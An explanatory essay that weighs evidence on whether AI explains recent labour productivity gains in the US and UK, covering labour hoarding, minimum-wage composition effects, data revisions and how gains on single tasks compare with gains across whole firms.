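Productivity growth had picked up in the UK and US by early 2026, so there was data to check the forecasts against. The columnist (probably Keynes) calls headline labour productivity growth in the two countries "excitingly strong", while admitting to a low threshold for excitement. The passage that OODA Loop reproduces gives two duller explanations before an AI boom. Uncertainty about tariffs may have made American companies hesitant to hire, and a higher minimum wage may have been eliminating low-paid jobs in Britain. Both could raise measured productivity, "but not really in the way we want".

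On 12 March 2026 Keynes discussed the same question on her podcast with John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor, who write the FT's newsletter The AI Shift. The FT's blurb for the episode is much bolder than the column. In it, the paper concedes that banks, consultancies and LinkedIn users exaggerate, but promises "unmistakable signs that AI is boosting productivity". A blurb is publicity, so the phrase isn't evidence that Keynes had changed her mind. The blurb and the column also don't have to conflict, because a programmer can plainly get more done with AI while the national figures rise for some other reason.

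### How productivity can rise when nobody produces more

Take an economy with 100 workers, of whom 90 produce £40 an hour and ten produce £15. The average is

(90 × 40 + 10 × 15) ÷ 100 = £37.50.

If a higher minimum wage then makes the ten low-paid jobs unprofitable and employers cut them, the average rises to £40, a productivity gain of nearly 7 per cent. Yet the remaining workers do the same work as before, and total output falls from £3,750 an hour to £3,600. This is a composition effect, since the average rises only because it no longer includes the low-paid workers.

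Under the tariff explanation, a company that can't tell what its imported parts will cost next year puts off hiring and asks its existing staff to cover the extra orders. Output per hour rises because people are working harder and nobody is spending time training newcomers. Much of the gain disappears when hiring resumes.

### The United States

Few people dispute that US productivity growth has sped up; the disagreement is about the cause. Philip Luck of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that output per hour grew by about 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022.

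Tariffs can't explain the early years of the pickup, because they became a major worry for American companies only in 2025, more than two years after it began. They may have added something to it that year.

Brynjolfsson, who has bet on the J-curve, thinks AI is behind the pickup. In an FT article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026), he estimates that productivity grew by roughly 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the past decade. He points out that statisticians had revised payroll growth down by about 403,000 jobs, while GDP grew by 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter. He calls high output from much less labour "the hallmark of productivity growth". Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, describes this as a move into the "harvest phase" of the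 J-curve, when earlier investment starts to produce gains.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. American payrolls cover about 160 million jobs, so removing 403,000 from the count raises output per worker by only a quarter of one per cent. The fourth-quarter figure looks doubtful too. In his Social Europe article, Frey gives labour productivity growth for that quarter as 1.8 per cent at an annual rate. For output to have grown by 3.7 per cent, hours would have had to grow by almost 2 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with shrinking labour input. The two figures cover slightly different parts of the economy, but output probably grew by less than Brynjolfsson believed in February.

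Frey prefers a San Francisco Fed productivity series that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It rose by 0.2 per cent over the year to the end of 2025. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS, it rose by 0.07 per cent while headline labour productivity rose by about 2.5 per cent.

Frey calls this series labour productivity, but it measures TFP, so capital deepening, including investment in new data centres, could account for part of the missing 2.4 points. The series is evidence against a boom in efficiency, which is what Brynjolfsson's harvest would normally look like. It is much weaker evidence on whether spending on computers has raised output per hour.

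Luck finds that annual growth in labour input was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–19, while output growth barely changed. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent. Hours were rising even from 1987 to 1995, before that boom, when office computers were already common but productivity grew by only 1.5 per cent a year. Luck thinks the present pickup looks more like the recovery after the 2009 recession, when productivity rose because firms had cut hours.

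A pattern like this could still come from AI if companies were using it to do the same work with fewer people. To test this, Luck compares industries using six measures of their exposure to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None predicts which industries cut back on labour after 2022, or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had held on to through 2021 while waiting for demand to recover does predict the cutbacks, even when he includes the AI measures in the same regression.

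This is the best evidence for the column's caution, though it replaces tariffs with a different labour-market explanation. It has two weaknesses. The detailed industry figures stop in 2024, so they miss the year Brynjolfsson is most excited about. Firms can also only let go of surplus workers once, so hoarding will stop being a good explanation if productivity keeps growing at 2.5 per cent long after those workers have gone.

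*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, finds that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth. But a small set of industries accounts for most of the national gain, and adoption explains little of the shift. Brookings (2026) reports that American workers use AI more than Europeans, and that this greater use is associated with a small productivity advantage across industries and no apparent difference in employment.

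The answer also depends on what counts as AI. Marginal Revolution's *AI is everywhere but in the productivity statistics…* (2025) quotes research that credits software, and research and development on software, with half of the 2 per cent annual growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. But that period starts five years before ChatGPT, and software includes programs that aren't AI, such as payroll programs. The post also expresses doubt about what the researchers, "or anyone, for that matter", mean by AI.

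In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts, included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline for the first time. By its figures, a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over a decade. CSIS calculates that if the labour-driven part of the pickup reverses completely, the government will have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more than planned.

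### The United Kingdom

In Britain, economists first have to establish whether productivity has risen at all. When the column appeared, the official figures were encouraging. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* puts growth at 1.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. But a few months later, the official headline figure showed output per hour falling by an average of 0.2 per cent a year over the two years to the second quarter of 2026.

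In *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, Pittaway and Hunsaker (2026) of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank focused on living standards, blame the Labour Force Survey. Statisticians use the survey to count workers, but its response rates have fallen. The two economists instead count employees from payroll tax records and the self-employed from tax returns, then multiply by average hours. This gives growth of 1.1 per cent a year over the same two years. Since May 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has advised users to rely on its own tax-based estimates.

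In 2025 employment grew by 1.7 per cent in the survey but fell by 0.1 per cent in the tax records. Both productivity measures use the same output figures, so that difference alone changes productivity growth by nearly two percentage points, more than even Goldman's forecast of the annual gain from AI. The tax-based series is also imperfect, because it still takes average hours from the survey and the latest count of the self-employed dates from 2023–24. But average hours barely changed, and output per job shows a similar recovery.

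The table gives average annual growth on the tax-based measure.

| Period | GDP | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Two years to mid-2024 | 0.9% | 1.6% | −0.7% |
| Two years to mid-2026 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

As in America, hours worked account for most of the change. GDP is growing more slowly than it did in the late 2010s, and productivity is growing faster only because hours have almost stopped growing. That looks like the sort of uptick Keynes distrusted.

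However, Pittaway and Hunsaker tested the minimum-wage explanation and found little support for it. They first looked for workers moving out of low-productivity industries. Hospitality, the industry usually suspected, employed 6.6 per cent of employees in mid-2026, the same share as in the late 2010s, and movement between 19 industries contributed almost nothing to productivity growth. They then looked at about 400 occupations, in case low-paid jobs were disappearing within industries. In the year to April 2025, jobs grew by 3.4 per cent in occupations with below-median pay and by 1.4 per cent in better-paid ones, the opposite of what a composition effect would require.

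The occupation test ends too early to be decisive. The minimum wage and employers' payroll taxes both rose in April 2025, so the data cover only the first month of higher costs, plus any cuts that employers made in advance. But a large effect is unlikely anyway. The Resolution Foundation estimated that the increases could eliminate around 80,000 jobs, or about 0.2 per cent of employment. Even if those workers had produced nothing, losing them would give average output per worker a one-off rise of about 0.2 per cent. To explain a single year of 1.1 per cent growth, Britain would have had to lose some 600,000 workers as unproductive, relative to the average, as the ten in the example above. The columnist was right to raise the possibility, but it now looks like a minor factor.

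Pittaway and Hunsaker also rule out the normal effect of a cooling jobs market, which, judging by the past, would explain only about a sixth of the improvement. They dismiss capital deepening a little too quickly, on the grounds that investment has stayed at 19 per cent of GDP. If the stock of equipment keeps growing at its old pace while growth in hours slows by 1.4 percentage points, equipment per hour grows 1.4 points faster. With a capital share of 30 per cent, that adds about 0.4 points to productivity growth without any rise in investment. Most of the 1.9-point improvement would remain, and they conclude that it looks like TFP.

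The improvement in output per job doesn't look much like AI, though. Information and communication contributed more than any other industry, about 0.5 percentage points a year, but it had already contributed 0.4 points in the late 2010s. Finance changed more, going from subtracting 0.7 points a year to subtracting nothing, mainly because its output stopped falling. That accounts for over a third of the improvement, and retail and hospitality account for much of the rest.

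*Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), published on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, compares 2023–25 with 2010–19 and finds slightly more evidence of an AI effect. Information and communication is again the largest contributor, and two industries that use AI, manufacturing and administrative services, also made gains. But finance, where one might expect chatbots to be useful, made a negative contribution. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) includes finance among the industries behind Britain's better tax-based figures, but it measures from 2019, so its comparison includes the pandemic. An industry's place in these rankings depends heavily on the starting year, so the rankings are a poor guide to what AI has done since late 2022.

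### What the statistics can miss

Faulty surveys and revisions add noise in both directions. Other problems are specific to AI, and they mostly hide gains.

One is quality. Bank Underground explains that information and communication contributed even more to British productivity in the 2010s than it does now, mainly because telecoms companies improved coverage and broadband speeds and statisticians adjusted the output figures to reflect this. If a chatbot subscription costs the same as last year but the answers are twice as good, the figures will show no extra output unless statisticians make a similar adjustment. Free services are even harder to measure because they have no price to adjust. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect signs of a transformation to be difficult to see in current statistics. Khanna (2026) reports in *Now you see it, now you don’t* that the economist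 Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in them.

Another problem is that most firms buy AI as a service. An industry's contribution to GDP is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a law firm has sales of £1 million, spends £100,000 on outside services and then adds £20,000 of AI subscriptions. Its contribution falls from £900,000 to £880,000 unless it wins more business, and its productivity falls too unless it saves hours. The £20,000 counts as output of the AI company, which may well be in California. So when a country uses AI heavily, part of the benefit can show up in another country's GDP.

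In recent British data the error may be in the opposite direction. The ONS's first estimates for each industry use turnover as a stand-in for value added, and Pittaway and Hunsaker note that this applies to all the figures since the start of 2024. Until the ONS subtracts the growing bill for AI, industries that buy a lot of it will look more productive than they are. The first revised figures, for 2024, haven't changed the broad picture.

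Mismeasurement can't explain every missing gain. If a company is serving many more customers with the same staff, its managers should notice, even if the official statistics miss it. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, argues in *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) that we should look for early signs in businesses as well as in the data.

### Large gains on tasks, small gains in firms

Experiments on single tasks have found large gains. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites two of the best known. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by nearly 40 per cent. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI made management consultants 12 to 25 per cent more productive on realistic work. But the effect shrinks beyond single tasks. Drawing on early academic evidence, McKinsey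 puts the gain for whole firms that adopt AI at around 4 per cent. In EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson, who helped develop the J-curve, finds a few case studies convincing but says that for the economy as a whole "we do not yet know for sure".

Executives report even less. Steven Davis and 12 co-authors surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries and found no marked increase in productivity so far, according to the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report*. Yet about 70 per cent of the firms were using AI, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Jobs-pocalypse or productivi-splosion?*. In Britain, 17 per cent of businesses say AI has raised their revenue per employee over the past three years, while 62 per cent expect it to do so over the next three.

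Much of the explanation is that firms use AI only a little. McClure, Sparks and colleagues, who surveyed American executives, call adoption widespread but shallow. The share of British businesses with at least ten employees that use AI doubled from 23 per cent in autumn 2023 to 46 per cent in June 2026, but Pittaway and Hunsaker report that only 4.6 per cent of businesses use it extensively. In the United States, workers used generative AI in 5.7 per cent of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024.

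That last figure goes a long way towards reconciling the experiments with the surveys. If people are 12 to 25 per cent more productive in 5.7 per cent of their hours, total output rises by

0.057 × 0.12 = 0.7 per cent, up to 0.057 × 0.25 = 1.4 per cent.

Spread over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, this is roughly 0.3 to 0.6 per cent a year. Few managers could notice a change that small while their prices, orders and staff were changing too. The savings in the writing experiment would give nearly 4 per cent in total, but at work, unlike in the laboratory, somebody still has to check the finished text. Frey expects this checking to be the bottleneck that holds AI back. Workers may also spend the time saved on something that adds nothing to sales.

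Brynjolfsson's figures imply 1.3 percentage points of extra American growth in 2025. By the same rough arithmetic, using mid-2025 usage and the consultants' results, AI might account for a quarter to a half of that, if no saved time was wasted. Usage has surely grown since, so the upper end could now be too low.

Davis and colleagues also asked executives what effect they expect AI to have on their firms over the next three years. On average, the executives forecast that it will raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. Workers at the same firms, however, expect AI to increase employment. If the executives are right, a real AI boom will look rather like a hiring slowdown in the national figures, and economists will have to distinguish the two by checking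 whether hours fall fastest in the industries that use AI most.
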